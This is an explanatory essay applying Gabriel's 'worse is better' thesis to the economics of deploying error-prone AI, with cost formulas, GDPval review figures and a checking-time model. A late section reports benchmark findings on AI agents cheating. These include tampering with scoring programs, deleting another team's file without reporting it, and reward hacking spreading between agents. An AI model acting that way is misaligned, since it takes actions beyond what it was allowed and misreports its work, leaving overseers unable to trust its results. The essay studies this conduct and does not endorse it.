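# Worse is better and the economic incentive to ship unreliable AI that saves human labour

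## The worse-is-better argument and its application to AI

"Worse is better" is the thesis that software which is simple to build but incomplete spreads further than software whose designers put correctness, consistency and completeness first. The American computer scientist Richard P. Gabriel proposed it between 1989 and 1991 to explain why the operating system Unix and the programming language C had beaten rivals he thought technically better. He called the second approach "the right thing".

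More recently, writers have applied the thesis to artificial intelligence. On many tasks, language models make more mistakes than a competent person would, but they finish in seconds work that would take that person an hour. A firm that pays for the hour but not for most of the mistakes has a reason to use the model anyway. The strength of that reason depends mainly on what it costs to check the output and who bears the errors that get through, neither of which Gabriel had to consider.

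### An explanation from the losing side

From 1984 to 1994 Gabriel had a company, Lucid, Inc., that sold Lisp, the programming language most closely tied to AI research at the time. By 1989 the Lisp business was going badly, partly because the AI companies that depended on it were floundering and had begun to blame Lisp for their failures. That spring, somebody asked Gabriel why people believed C and Unix were better. He joked that worse is better, and then tried to make up an argument for it.

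Gabriel presented the argument in a keynote speech to a European Lisp conference in Cambridge in March 1990. The audience sat silent, and then two prominent computer scientists, Gerald Sussman and Carl Hewitt, attacked it. The British trade press reported that Gabriel had pronounced Lisp dead. He hid the talk, and it would probably have stayed hidden if a new employee, Jamie Zawinski, had not looked through his computer directories about a year later. Zawinski sent the worse-is-better passages to friends at Carnegie Mellon University, who sent them to friends at Bell Labs, where Unix was created. The magazine *AI Expert* printed the piece in June 1991.

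The famous passages on worse is better come from a longer and more cheerful paper. In *Lisp*, Gabriel (1994) reported that the Lisp language had become nearly standardised, supported a commercial sector and ran fast, but that its community had still "failed to do as well as it could have". He used worse is better to explain that shortfall.

*The Rise of Worse is Better*, the excerpt of Gabriel's that circulated, describes two schools of design that value the same four qualities but rank them differently. In the table, "interface" means what a user of the software has to know and do, and "implementation" means the code behind it.

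| Quality | The right thing (the "MIT approach") | Worse is better (the "New Jersey approach") |
|---|---|---|
| Simplicity | Needed in both interface and implementation, and more in the interface | The most important quality of all, and more so in the implementation |
| Correctness | Needed in every observable respect, without exception | Needed too, but being simple is slightly better than being correct |
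| Consistency | As important as correctness, and worth a little simplicity or completeness | May give way to simplicity, though dropping rare cases is better still |
| Completeness | Must cover all the cases one can reasonably expect | Should cover them, but gives way to any other quality, and must do so when it threatens a simple implementation |

The two schools differ mostly in the first row. Both want simplicity, but the MIT designer takes on extra work to make the system simple to use, while the New Jersey designer keeps it simple to build and leaves the user to deal with any resulting difficulty. Gabriel admitted that he had caricatured the New Jersey school, but he thought that even the caricature had a better chance of survival than the MIT school.

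### The interrupted system call

His example is a conversation between two programmers, one from MIT and one from Berkeley who worked on Unix. The man from MIT had been reading the Unix source code and wanted to know how it dealt with an old difficulty:

1. A program asks the operating system to do something lengthy, such as moving data in or out. On the program's side this request is usually a single instruction.
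2. Halfway through, an interrupt arrives, and the operating system must save the program's state so that the program can resume afterwards.
3. Part of that state is the program counter, which marks the instruction that the program has reached. Since the whole request is one instruction, the counter cannot show how far the operation had got.
4. The system routine therefore has to back out of the operation or press forward with it.

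The MIT man thought the right thing was to back out of the request. The system would reset the program counter to the instruction that made the request, and the program would make it again after the interrupt, so the program's author would never need to know that anything had happened. The MIT man could find no code in Unix that did this. The Unix man explained that the routine always finished, but sometimes returned an error code meaning that it had failed to do the job. A correct program had to check the error code and decide whether to try again.

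The MIT man objected that this made the implementation simple but the interface complicated. The Unix man agreed but thought it was the right trade-off, because programmers could easily add the extra test and loop.

Backing out requires the operating system's developers to write a good deal of difficult code once. Returning an error code takes them almost no work, but every programmer who makes such a call must write a few lines to handle it. If a programmer forgets those lines, the program has a fault that appears only when an interrupt arrives at the wrong moment. The Unix design may well require more human work in total, but it requires less from the system's developers, who decide when to ship.

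Gabriel argues that the clumsier design wins mostly because of hardware and timing. Half of all computers are worse than the median computer, and Unix and C ran on them because they were small and easy to move between machines. They offered perhaps 50 to 80 per cent of what a user wanted, which was enough for them to spread first and improve later. The right thing arrives late because it tends to develop in one of two ways. It may grow into a big system, like Common Lisp, whose last 20 per cent takes 80 per cent of the effort and which then needs the most sophisticated hardware. Or it may become a small, elegant design, like the Lisp dialect Scheme, that takes forever to finish and that few people can make run fast. Gabriel remarked that the AI software of his day developed in the first way. People who use the thesis to explain the success of AI are therefore treating AI as the worse-is-better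 design, whereas in 1990 it was an example of the right thing losing.

He attached a condition that people who quote him tend to leave out. He wrote that it would be wrong to conclude that C was the proper vehicle for AI programs, because the "50% solution has to be basically right, and in this case it isn't." He did not say how much wrongness "basically" allows. Without the condition, the thesis would predict that anything cheap and bad succeeds, but most cheap, bad software disappears.

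### Doubts about the thesis

Gabriel was among the first to attack worse is better. In the winter of 1991 he wrote an essay against it under the pseudonym Nickieben Bourbaki, supposedly a childhood friend correcting him, and the following autumn he replied under his own name. That reply, *Is Worse Really Better?*, described designers who care almost exclusively about "implementation simplicity and performance" and who work on the other qualities only enough to get the job done. Performance was not one of the original four qualities, and adding it makes the winning software sound less bad. For a conference panel in 2000 Gabriel wrote two position papers, one against the thesis and one for it, and later admitted that he still could not decide.

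Jim Waldo, an engineer at Sun Microsystems, disagreed with Gabriel's essay in a December 2003 post titled "Worse is worse". C2 Wiki's *Worse Is Better*, a page that collects programmers' arguments over the essay, preserves his summary that the classic essay "is either misunderstood or wrong". Waldo argued that Lisp was the better language by Gabriel's standards, but that C produced faster code, was easier to master and to use in groups, and ran on cheaper machines, so people who chose C were choosing the better product by their own standards. He explained the victory of VHS video tape over Betamax in the same way, since VHS cassettes held longer recordings and the players cost less. He also argued that Unix had the advantage of actually existing over Multics, the more ambitious system it outlived. Waldo objected most to engineers using the slogan to excuse shoddy work, on the theory that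 customers neither notice quality nor will pay for it.

Waldo's objection to the word "worse" is right, and a careful version of the argument is compatible with it. A buyer who chooses the less accurate of two products because it is cheaper to run has weighed accuracy against cost, which is not a mistake. But Waldo does not discuss the fact that the buyers in his examples also live with the defects. The person who chose the VHS recorder was also the person who watched the fuzzier picture. When one party chooses the product and another lives with its defects, "better by the buyer's standards" is a much weaker recommendation.

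*What "Worse is Better vs The Right Thing" is really about*, a programmer's essay, accepts that Gabriel's two camps are real and well named but argues that he defined them wrongly, because their disagreement is ultimately not about simplicity. This matters for AI because a large language model is not a small program that is easy to move between machines, so the thesis would hardly apply if it were only about simplicity of implementation. A looser pattern does apply, in which a product gives up some quality that experts value and wins because it lowers a cost that buyers notice.

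### The argument for AI, in premises

In this section, a system is lossy if it gets some share of cases wrong by its nature, as lossy compression discards part of a photograph to make the file smaller. Its error rate, q, is the share of its outputs that are wrong before anyone checks them. An escaped error is a wrong output that somebody uses because nobody caught it. In supervised use, a person checks each AI output before anyone relies on it; in unattended use, nobody checks.

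Unix was incomplete, which is a different failing from being lossy. Gabriel's New Jersey designers readily sacrificed completeness but compromised correctness only slightly. A language model comes closer to the reverse, since it attempts almost any request but gets some wrong.

The argument then runs as follows.

1. On some task, the AI system has a higher error rate than the alternative, which may be a trained person or a program that specialists built to be correct.
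2. The AI system needs less human work per task.
3. The buyer pays for that human work.
4. Therefore the buyer prefers the AI system.

The conclusion follows only if we also assume that the work saved is worth more to the buyer than the extra errors cost. Most disagreement about the argument is about this unstated assumption.

The first premise is a claim about particular tasks at a particular date. Error rates have fallen quickly, and where a model already errs less than the people who would otherwise do the job, the buyer is choosing the more accurate option, which is no paradox. But there is a reason to expect some errors to remain. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow's blog post *Because It Doesn't Have To* (2026) starts from a saying of the networking researcher Jim Kurose, that the internet works so well because it doesn't have to. The internet's lower layers do not guarantee delivery.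 They would meet their specification even if every packet of data went missing, and this lack of guarantees lets them be simple and powerful. A higher layer, TCP, aims at delivery by starting again when something fails, but even TCP may report that it has failed.

Fortnow holds that machine learning works well for the same reason. A neural network uses the softmax function to turn its internal scores into probabilities, none of which is exactly zero. When a problem is too hard to solve outright, the network can divide the probability among several answers. For instance, if a model cannot work out the rule behind a generator of numbers that only look random, it does best to treat all outputs as equally likely. Because the network is allowed to be wrong, it can do as well as it can on problems where a method that had to be certain would produce no answer.

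This explains why lossy systems can be so capable, but it is less reassuring about using them. The tiny probabilities that the softmax leaves on absurd answers rarely matter in practice. The errors come from hard cases, where several answers look plausible and some are wrong. One reader commented on the post that users never see the probabilities, only one answer drawn from the distribution, and that verifying it takes a lot of work.

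*AI is Worse Is Better*, a 2025 essay that applies Gabriel's thesis to programming with language models, centres on the second and third premises. It cites a *Wired* survey in which nearly three quarters of 730 software engineers used such models at least weekly. It also cites Google's annual study of software teams, which found in 2024 that AI was hurting the stability of what they delivered, and a report by the firm GitClear of a steep rise in duplicated and quickly rewritten code. The essay concludes that whether such complaints are valid "doesn't really matter". It argues that half the right thing is available for twenty dollars a month and will improve, and that law, medicine and most other fields will follow programming.

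The survey is good evidence that engineers find the models useful, but it gives little support to the stronger claim, because an engineer who uses a model every week may read every line it writes, in which case a competent person is still supervising the work. The essay quotes Gabriel's advice to release half of the right thing and let it spread, but omits the warning that immediately follows, that the half must be basically right. If the complaints about stability were serious enough, they would matter a great deal by Gabriel's own argument.

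A cautionary short story about a world taken over by mediocre AI shows what happens to the unstated premise when the person who buys a product is not the one who suffers from its flaws. A company named Vastum buys an architecture firm, dismisses nearly all the architects and lets customers design buildings by talking to a chatbot. A developer orders an apartment block. The basement is in the wrong place for the pipes, the plans have no boiler room, the windows let in the summer heat, and mould never leaves the walls. The price was so low that the developer still makes more money than he would have with real architects, even after paying for repairs. The tenants have to live with the remaining defects because a housing shortage leaves them nowhere else to go. The story's writer considers the full scenario, which ends in nuclear war, very unlikely because the public would have to accept such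 products far more willingly than it does now. Even without that assumption, the chatbot is more profitable for the developer, because most of the damage falls on somebody else.

In a related but more formal economic analysis, *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that arrangements with a person in the loop are unstable, and that without shared means of verification and proper pricing of liability, "the market will rationally drift" away from human control. The paper calls the result a hollow economy, in which measured output is high while its real usefulness collapses. This prediction is theoretical and conditional. If who pays for undetected errors changes, the same reasoning can lead a firm to keep its checkers.

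### Where Unix and AI part company

The comparison with Unix fails on an important point, because users did not adopt Unix to reduce their own work. Unix saved its builders work and gave its users something they had lacked, a decent operating system on a machine they could afford. In return, users did extra work, such as writing tests and loops around system calls. The AI argument needs the user's work to fall, because premise 2 is about the labour of the firm or agency that runs the system, not the developer's. If that firm has to check each output and try again when it is wrong, as Unix programmers did with system calls, the saving shrinks, and it disappears when judging an answer takes as long as producing one.

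Checking also took far less work for the Unix programmer. The system call returned an error when it failed, so a few lines of code, written once, could catch every such failure. TCP likewise detects failed transmissions. A language model's wrong answers are usually as fluent as its right ones, so someone who knows the subject has to read every answer. The exceptions are tasks with a mechanical test, such as code that must pass a set of checks or a mathematical proof written in a form that a computer can verify. For these tasks, detecting failures and retrying works nearly as well as it did in Unix.

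*Some Simple Economics of AGI* warns that avoiding the expense by having a second model check the first "manufactures false confidence", because two models with the same assumptions tend to have the same blind spots. The warning is weaker when the models are less alike, and a checker that shares none of the first model's weaknesses would catch many of its errors.

AI can also reduce what a buyer pays for human work without much reducing the work itself. The Vastum story describes a freelance translator whose agency pays less for proofreading than for translating. The agency has begun sending her machine translations to "proofread", which are so poor that correcting them takes nearly as long as translating from scratch, for less pay. This is one person's experience, reported second-hand, but it shows how a buyer can save money even when premise 2 is close to false.

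AI resembles Unix more closely when people use it for something they would otherwise go without. Willison (2025) quoted the technology analyst Benedict Evans on the early uses of new technologies. Early personal computers could not run a bank, and early web browsers could not replace serious graphics software, but they did "something else", which attracted investment and new companies. Evans asked what that might be for generative AI, and where an error rate could be "a feature, not a bug". *AI is Worse Is Better* offers a partial answer in its example of medical advice. It says that anyone who can choose between a doctor and ChatGPT should choose the doctor, but that for the many people who have no doctor they can reach or afford, the chatbot may be the least bad option. This use saves no wages, but it gives people a flawed service where they had none, much as a cheap computer did for its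 owner in 1985.

A firm that already employs somebody competent saves money by replacing them with AI only if the AI's price, the cost of checking its work and whatever its errors cost the firm itself add up to less than that person costs.

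## What people, supervised AI and unattended AI cost per task

A firm choosing between a person and an AI system has to compare the full cost of a finished task. That includes the work itself, paid for in wages or running costs, and may include paying someone to review the output and repair the errors the review catches. Each error that escapes costs a further c. The comparison is simplest when the deployer, meaning the firm or agency that runs the system, bears all of c, but many deployers bear only part of it.

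### A worked example

Let h be what a person costs per task and p the share of tasks that the person gets wrong. For the AI, a is the running cost per task and q the error rate. A reviewer costs r per output and catches a share s of the errors, and repairing a caught error costs f. The expected cost of a task is then:

- for a person, h + pc
- for supervised AI, a + r + qsf + q(1 − s)c
- for unattended AI, a + qc

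The last two terms for supervised AI cover the errors the reviewer catches and the errors the reviewer misses. Caught errors make up a share qs of all outputs and cost f each to fix, while missed errors make up a share q(1 − s) and cost c each. Unattended use avoids the cost of review and repairs, but every error costs c.

Suppose a person takes 30 minutes per task at $0.60 a minute and makes an error in 2% of tasks. The AI costs $0.50 per task and makes an error in 4%. Review takes 8 minutes per task at the same wage and catches 90% of the AI's errors, and a person redoes each task with a caught error for $18. If an uncaught error costs $100, the totals are as follows.

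| Cost per task | Person | Supervised AI | Unattended AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing the work | $18.00 | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| Review | none | $4.80 | none |
| Repair of caught errors | none | $0.65 | none |
| Escaped errors at $100 each | $2.00 | $0.40 | $4.00 |
| Total | $20.00 | $6.35 | $4.50 |
| Escaped errors per 1,000 tasks | 20 | 4 | 40 |

Unattended use is the cheapest, although it lets through ten times as many errors as supervised use and twice as many as the person. Over 1,000 tasks, removing the reviewer saves $5,448 in review and repairs but lets through 36 more errors, or about $151 saved per extra error. The firm therefore saves money by skipping review until c, the cost of an escaped error, exceeds about $151.

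Paying a person to do the task is much harder to justify. Unattended AI saves $17,500 over 1,000 tasks and adds 20 errors, or $875 per extra error. A firm that considers only these two options will therefore run the AI unchecked unless an error costs more than $875, nearly fifty times the wage for the task. It may also miss a cheaper option. At c = $500, switching from the person to unattended AI cuts the cost per task by about a quarter, from $28.00 to $20.50, but supervised AI would cost $7.95.

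Supervised AI beats the person at any value of c in this example because it costs less and lets through fewer errors. The comparison is partly unfair because nobody reviews the person's work. If the same reviewer checked that work on the same terms, only 2 errors per 1,000 tasks would escape, and the reviewed person would become the cheapest option once c passed about $8,600. Few errors in office tasks cost that much, but some in medicine and engineering do. The example also assumes that redone work is always right. If the person who redoes a task errs 2% of the time, supervised AI costs another seven cents per task.

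Most of the cost of supervised use is the reviewer's time, $4.80 out of $6.35. A free model would save the firm only 50 cents a task, and halving the error rate would save about the same. For unattended use, halving the error rate cuts the cost from $4.50 to $2.50. Better models therefore reduce the cost of unattended use much more than that of supervised use, and they widen the range in which unattended use is cheapest. At an error rate of 2%, the firm should keep its reviewer only if an escaped error costs more than about $285. At that rate the AI would err no more often than the person, so the unreviewed person could not be cheaper, whatever an escaped error costs. These figures assume eight minutes of review, though a firm can also choose how much to check.

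The break-even values are useful because firms often have only a vague idea of what an error costs them, and can more easily say whether c is above or below $151 than name a figure. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) proposes that studies of AI at work report this number, which it calls the break-even defect cost. It is the working time that the AI saves per task, divided by the increase in the share of finished tasks that contain a defect. If a tool saves 18 minutes per task and leaves defects in three more of every hundred tasks, it saves time overall only when a defect takes less than 600 minutes to deal with.

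Lijo applies this to an earlier experiment in which management consultants worked on a problem chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Without AI, they took 37.7 minutes on average and 84.5% of them got the right answer. With GPT-4 and some instruction in using it, they took 26.2 minutes and 60.0% were right. Dividing the 11.5 minutes saved by the 24.5-point rise in wrong answers gives a break-even point of about 47 minutes per error. Using GPT-4 therefore saves time overall only if the client can discover and undo a wrong recommendation in less than that, which is little more time than the analysis took without AI. GPT-4 is now an old model and the task was chosen to be hard for it, so the result doesn't estimate what AI does for consultants today. It does show how extra errors can outweigh a substantial time saving under almost any realistic estimate of the time each error wastes.

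### When the alternative is no service

People who cannot afford a lawyer or a translator would often go without one if they didn't use AI. Going without costs nothing and produces no errors, but it leaves them with no legal help or translation.

Let v be what a correctly done task is worth to the user, and let c include the loss of that value when the output is wrong. A service is then worth having if its total cost per task is less than v. Suppose the task in the example is worth $10 to a user. A person, at $20.00, costs more than the task is worth. Supervised AI leaves the user $3.65 better off than doing without, and unattended AI leaves them $5.50 better off. Since this user would not hire a person anyway, it doesn't matter to them that the AI makes twice as many mistakes as a professional, whose error rate is 2%.

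This is a strong argument for cheap, fallible services, but some are still worse than nothing. If the user cannot get a reviewer, unattended AI is worth using only while an error costs less than $237.50, far below the $875 at which the firm would have gone back to a person. Above $237.50, it is better to leave the task undone. For a service that is nearly free to run, the harm from a wrong answer (c) must be less than roughly the value of a right one (v) divided by the error rate (q). At an error rate of 4%, a wrong answer may therefore do up to 25 times as much harm as a right answer does good. A chatbot that suggests recipes will easily meet this condition, but one that recommends doses of a dangerous drug may not, even for a patient who has no doctor.

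### GDPval and the cost of review

The worked example uses invented numbers. In September 2025 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, published a test that measured most of the same quantities. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) contains tasks from professionals in 44 occupations, with 14 years of experience on average, including legal briefs, engineering designs and nursing care plans. On 220 of the tasks, other professionals compared a model's work with the human expert's without being told which was which.

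OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025), which announced the test, reported that leading models could do the tasks "roughly 100x faster and 100x cheaper than industry experts". It added that these figures covered only the models' running time and fees, not the human oversight, repeated attempts and integration that a workplace would need. In the formula, this amounts to comparing a with h and setting every other cost to zero.

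Patwardhan and colleagues also estimated what happens when an expert reviews the output and redoes the failures. For GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest model, the calculation runs like this:

1. The model produces a draft in about 4.5 minutes.
2. An expert reviews it, which takes 109 minutes on average and costs $86.
3. If the draft is not better than the human expert's version, the expert does the whole task by hand, which takes 404 minutes and costs $361. GPT-5's drafts won 39% of the comparisons, so this happens 61% of the time.

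The expected time is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes, which is 1.12 times faster than working without the model. An expert who keeps asking for new drafts until one is good enough needs about 291 minutes, which is 1.39 times faster. Costs fall slightly more, by factors of 1.18 and 1.63.

| Model | Drafts better than the expert's | Speed without review | Speed with review, one try | Speed with review, repeated tries |
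|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 times | 0.87 times | 0.46 times |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 times | 1.08 times | 1.28 times |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 times | 1.12 times | 1.39 times |

The two ways of counting rank the models in opposite orders. GPT-4o was the fastest of the four and cost about a five-thousandth as much as the expert, but experts who reviewed its drafts and redid the failures would have lost time by using it. GPT-5 took the longest to produce a draft but saved experts the most time.

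In some respects the reviewed figures understate the savings from using the models. They count a draft as a failure when it is only as good as the expert's, and they include the time for a complete redo even when the only fault may be a badly formatted slide. They also leave out review of the human expert's work, which many firms would check too. Lijo recalculated the speed-up assuming that repairing a failed draft could take anywhere from no time to as long as a full redo, and got a range from 1.12 to 3.56 times. The quality of the model has very little effect on the top of that range, because review alone takes 27% of the time the expert would need for the whole task. Even a model that produced perfect drafts instantly could make this workflow only about 3.7 times faster. However, the 109-minute review time comes from experts who were grading work for a study, and a supervisor who knows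 the job and the client may review much faster.

The figures favour the models in another respect, because they assume that the reviewing expert notices every failure. That leaves no undetected errors, so the calculation omits c, and Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that it does not account for catastrophic mistakes. When they asked experts to judge how serious GPT-5's failures were, the most common verdict was that the work was usable but worse than the human version. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including roughly 3% that were "catastrophic", a category that covers failures such as giving a wrong diagnosis or recommending fraud.

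That 3% matters because c in the formula is the average cost of an escaped error. Suppose that in the worked example 97% of escaped errors cost $20 and 3% cost $10,000. The average is then about $319, so supervised use costs $7.23 per task and unattended use costs $13.28. But a firm that tried unattended AI on 100 tasks would expect four errors, and most likely all four would be $20 ones. It would conclude that c was $20 and that the reviewer wasn't worth paying for.

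### What newer models change

GPT-5's results are now more than a year old. The *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, run by the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, tests current models on the same tasks and lets them browse the web and run programs. In late November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest rating at 1866, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full at 1857 and the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro at 1856. The margins of error are about 26 points, so the three are effectively tied. The fifteen highest-rated entries are all models released since July 2026.

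These ratings come from comparing the models' work with each other, and no human expert takes part, so they show which model does the tasks best but don't provide a new value for the 39%. If a model's drafts beat the expert's 80% of the time and everything else stayed the same, reviewed work would be about 2.1 times faster than unaided work if the model had one try, and 2.8 times faster if it had repeated tries. That is a large improvement on GPT-5 but far short of a hundredfold speedup. As drafts improve, review takes up a larger share of the remaining time, so the incentive to skip it grows.

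On some narrow tasks, review may already add nothing. Lijo had a small Anthropic model, Claude Haiku 5.5, write short briefs with nine financial figures taken from company filings published after its training data was collected. It made no errors in 140 briefs. If these count as independent trials, its true error rate is below 2.1% with 95% confidence. A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, reviewed 20 of the drafts line by line and corrected nothing. Having the small model write and the stronger one review cost 2.2 times as much and took 3.2 times as long as having the stronger model do the whole job, with no errors either way. Copying figures from standard forms is some of the easiest office work to get right, so this result does not carry over to legal briefs.

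### When extra accuracy is not worth buying

So far the AI's error rate has been held constant, but a firm can often pay for a lower one, for instance by using a larger model or training it on more examples of the task. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) models how much accuracy a firm should buy.

In experiments with fine-tuning (further training of an existing model for a particular job), accuracy improved predictably with more data, more training and larger models, but by less and less each time. Raising accuracy from good to nearly perfect can cost orders of magnitude more than making it good in the first place.

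They then estimate how much accuracy saves. They treat a task as a set of classification decisions, such as whether a weld is sound. A more accurate AI leaves less uncertainty for a person to resolve, and people make less uncertain decisions faster. They use entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory, to convert accuracy into a share of the person's working time.

The firm buys accuracy until the next improvement would cost more than the labour it would save. If it reaches the accuracy the task requires, it automates the task completely. If it stops earlier, it automates the task partially and keeps a person for the rest. If building the system costs more than all the labour it could save, the firm does not automate. Li and colleagues find that partial automation is often the cheapest choice and expect it to remain so permanently for many tasks.

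The worked example can show why a firm accepts some errors. Suppose that every halving of the error rate doubles the AI's running cost, starting from $0.50 at 4%. With c at $100, unattended AI costs $4.50 per task at an error rate of 4%, $3.00 at 2%, $3.00 at 1% and $4.50 at 0.5%. The cheapest error rate lies between 1% and 2%, and a firm that insisted on 0.5% would be no better off than one that stayed at 4%. The cost of an error has to quadruple before the cheapest error rate halves.

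To get figures for the real economy, Li and colleagues applied the model to computer vision, where there is plenty of data on the cost of accuracy. They identified 420 visual tasks in 263 occupations and used a survey of 3,778 people familiar with the work to find how accurately each task must be done. For firms that build their own systems, only about 11% of this work, measured by pay, was worth automating, and most of the saving came from partial automation. The share rises sharply when many firms use one system. A system that costs $100,000 to develop adds $20 to the cost of each task if one firm uses it 5,000 times, but ten cents if a whole industry uses it a million times.

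Large language models are already shared in this way, so the 11% figure is a poor guide to how far they will spread. Li and colleagues argue that the shape of the cost curve also applies to these models, and it probably applies better than the 11% figure does.

Using their result to predict that people will stay involved has a more serious problem. The model takes the accuracy a task requires as an input, based on what experts said. A firm in the model either reaches that standard with AI alone or pays a person to close the gap. It cannot choose the "worse is better" option of running the AI below the standard and letting the errors through, as the firm with c at $100 does in the worked example. Partial automation is therefore the stable outcome only where customers, regulators or the cost of errors hold the firm to the standard.

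In *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, Banerjee and Singh (2026) do let the firm trade reliability against cost. In their model, an organisation replaces a person when the AI costs less, after adding the expected costs of unreliability, legal trouble and damaged reputation to the price of each. Replacement can therefore be sudden. If c is $500 and the firm in the example has no reviewers, it keeps all its staff while the AI errs in 6% of tasks, because unattended AI costs $30.50 per task and a person costs $28.00. At 5%, unattended AI costs $25.50, and the firm has reason to replace everyone doing that task at once.

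The two models differ on the most demanding work. Banerjee and Singh assume that the cost of more capable AI rises no faster than the pay of more skilled people, though they say this may not hold everywhere. If the last few points of accuracy cost as much as Li and colleagues estimate, the assumption fails for tasks that need near-perfect results, and people keep doing those tasks for longer.

### Why one error rate does not describe a model

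A deployer who wants to use the formula needs q for its own tasks, and no published score provides it. Published scores do show that current models differ widely. Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It includes a test of how often AI agents (models that carry out a job in many steps, using software tools) cheat on ordinary tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, cheated in 62.8%, and that the seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic.

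The test has 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, and each agent tries every variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the program that scores the work, and reaching the stated goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space on storage that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

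These percentages measure cheating, which is different from error. An agent that never cheats can still misread a contract, and scenarios designed to reveal cheating may offer more opportunities for it than a normal working day. If the percentages were error rates, unattended AI in the worked example would cost $1.30 per task with the best model and $63.30 with the worst, a much bigger gap than the one between AI and a person.

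Cheating also does damage that honest mistakes do not, because it produces work that appears finished. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), warns that cheating can mislead users where success is hard to verify, and can make tests overstate what a model can do. In the formula, cheating both raises q and lowers s. If the reviewer in the example caught half of the errors instead of 90%, supervised use would cost $7.66 instead of $6.35. Perversely, the firm would then have less reason to keep the reviewer, and would do better without one unless an escaped error cost more than about $258.

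A single model can have different rates for different kinds of failure. Gray Swan found that Gemini 4 Hydrogen cheated in 18.6% of runs. The model scored 17.0% on a test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and 30.7% on a test of manipulative design.

The rate also depends on the work and on how the deployer sets up the model. In tests by Patwardhan and colleagues, models did best on tasks that take a person less than two hours and got steadily worse as tasks became longer. GPT-5 did worse when the instructions left out details such as where to find the relevant data. A prompt telling it to check its work and inspect the pages it produced raised its win rate by five percentage points and removed a fault that had put black squares in more than half of its PDF files. Artificial Analysis rates Claude Fable 5.2 at 1830 on its highest effort setting and 1753 on the next one down,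 so a firm that chooses the lower setting to save money gets less reliable work from the same model.

For many tasks it is unclear what counts as an error. Two experts who compared the same pieces of work for GDPval agreed on the better one only 71% of the time. New experts who reviewed GPT-5's supposed failures preferred the model's version in about 23% of their ratings. So part of a firm's measured q is disagreement among its own staff.

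Finally, an agent's behaviour can depend on what other agents do. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. The agents learned that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. In the first round, before any teammate had submitted work, 33% cheated, compared with 94% of agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one.

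A deployer that tested one agent working alone would therefore badly underestimate a team's error rate. It would also be wrong to treat the team's errors as independent, because agents can copy one another. Forty errors scattered over 1,000 tasks may cost $100 each, as the formula assumes, but forty that arrive together could overwhelm the people who have to fix them.

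## How much checking is worth paying for

The reviewer in the worked example spent eight minutes on every output, and the firm could only keep that review or drop it. Most firms can also choose how long a review takes, from a one-minute skim to a twenty-minute study. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo works out how long a reviewer should spend, using a method from search theory, which researchers for the US Navy developed in the 1940s. The method treats an error in a draft much like a ship to be found at sea.

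### The checking threshold

The model measures all costs in minutes of working time and assumes that a draft contains at most one error that matters. It includes all of c, regardless of who bears it.

1. A draft contains an error with probability q. If there is one, a checker who looks for V minutes finds it with probability 1 − exp(−V/κ), where κ is the average time it takes to find an error. If κ is 5, five minutes of checking finds 63% of errors, ten minutes 86% and fifteen minutes 95%.
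2. An error that the checker finds takes R minutes to repair, and one that escapes costs c minutes. Finding an error therefore saves c − R.
3. The expected cost of checking for V minutes, including repairs and escaped errors, is V + qc − q(c − R)(1 − exp(−V/κ)).
4. After V minutes, a little more checking saves q(c − R)/κ × exp(−V/κ) minutes for every minute spent. The checker should continue until this falls to one.
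5. The saving is largest at the very start, when it equals q(c − R)/κ. If even that is less than one, checking never pays. This happens when q is below κ/(c − R), which is the checking threshold, q†.
6. Above the threshold, the saving falls to one after κ ln(q/q†) minutes, which is the best checking time.

Suppose an error takes five minutes to find and ten to repair, and an escaped error takes ten hours to fix. Then, in minutes, κ = 5, R = 10 and c = 600, and the threshold is 5/590, or about 0.85%.

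| AI's error rate | Best checking time | Errors found | Escaped errors per 1,000 tasks | Total cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 min | 97% | 8.5 | 25.8 min |
| 10% | 12.3 min | 92% | 8.5 | 18.3 min |
| 5% | 8.9 min | 83% | 8.5 | 14.4 min |
| 2% | 4.3 min | 58% | 8.5 | 9.5 min |
| 1% | 0.8 min | 15% | 8.5 | 5.9 min |
| 0.5% | none | none | 5.0 | 3.0 min |

The total includes time spent on checking, repairs and errors that checking misses, but not time spent instructing the AI. Without checking, errors from an AI that errs in 10% of tasks would take up 60 minutes per task on average, so twelve minutes of checking is well worth the time.

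The same method improves on both of the firm's options in the worked example. A reviewer who catches 90% of errors in eight minutes has a κ of about 3.5. At $0.60 a minute, the $100 error costs as much as 167 minutes of the reviewer's time and the $18 repair takes 30 minutes, which puts the threshold at about 2.5%. The AI errs in 4% of tasks, so some checking is worthwhile, but only about a minute and a half. That catches little more than a third of the errors and brings the total cost to $4.25 per task, compared with $4.50 for no review and $6.35 for the full eight minutes. The result depends on the first minute of checking being the most productive, which is a reasonable assumption for a misplaced decimal point but less so for a flaw in a long argument.

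### Why a better model is faster but not cleaner

In every row of the table that involves any checking, 8.5 errors per thousand tasks go uncaught. When the AI's error rate falls from 10% to 2%, checking takes eight minutes less per task, but the people who use the finished work see as many mistakes as before.

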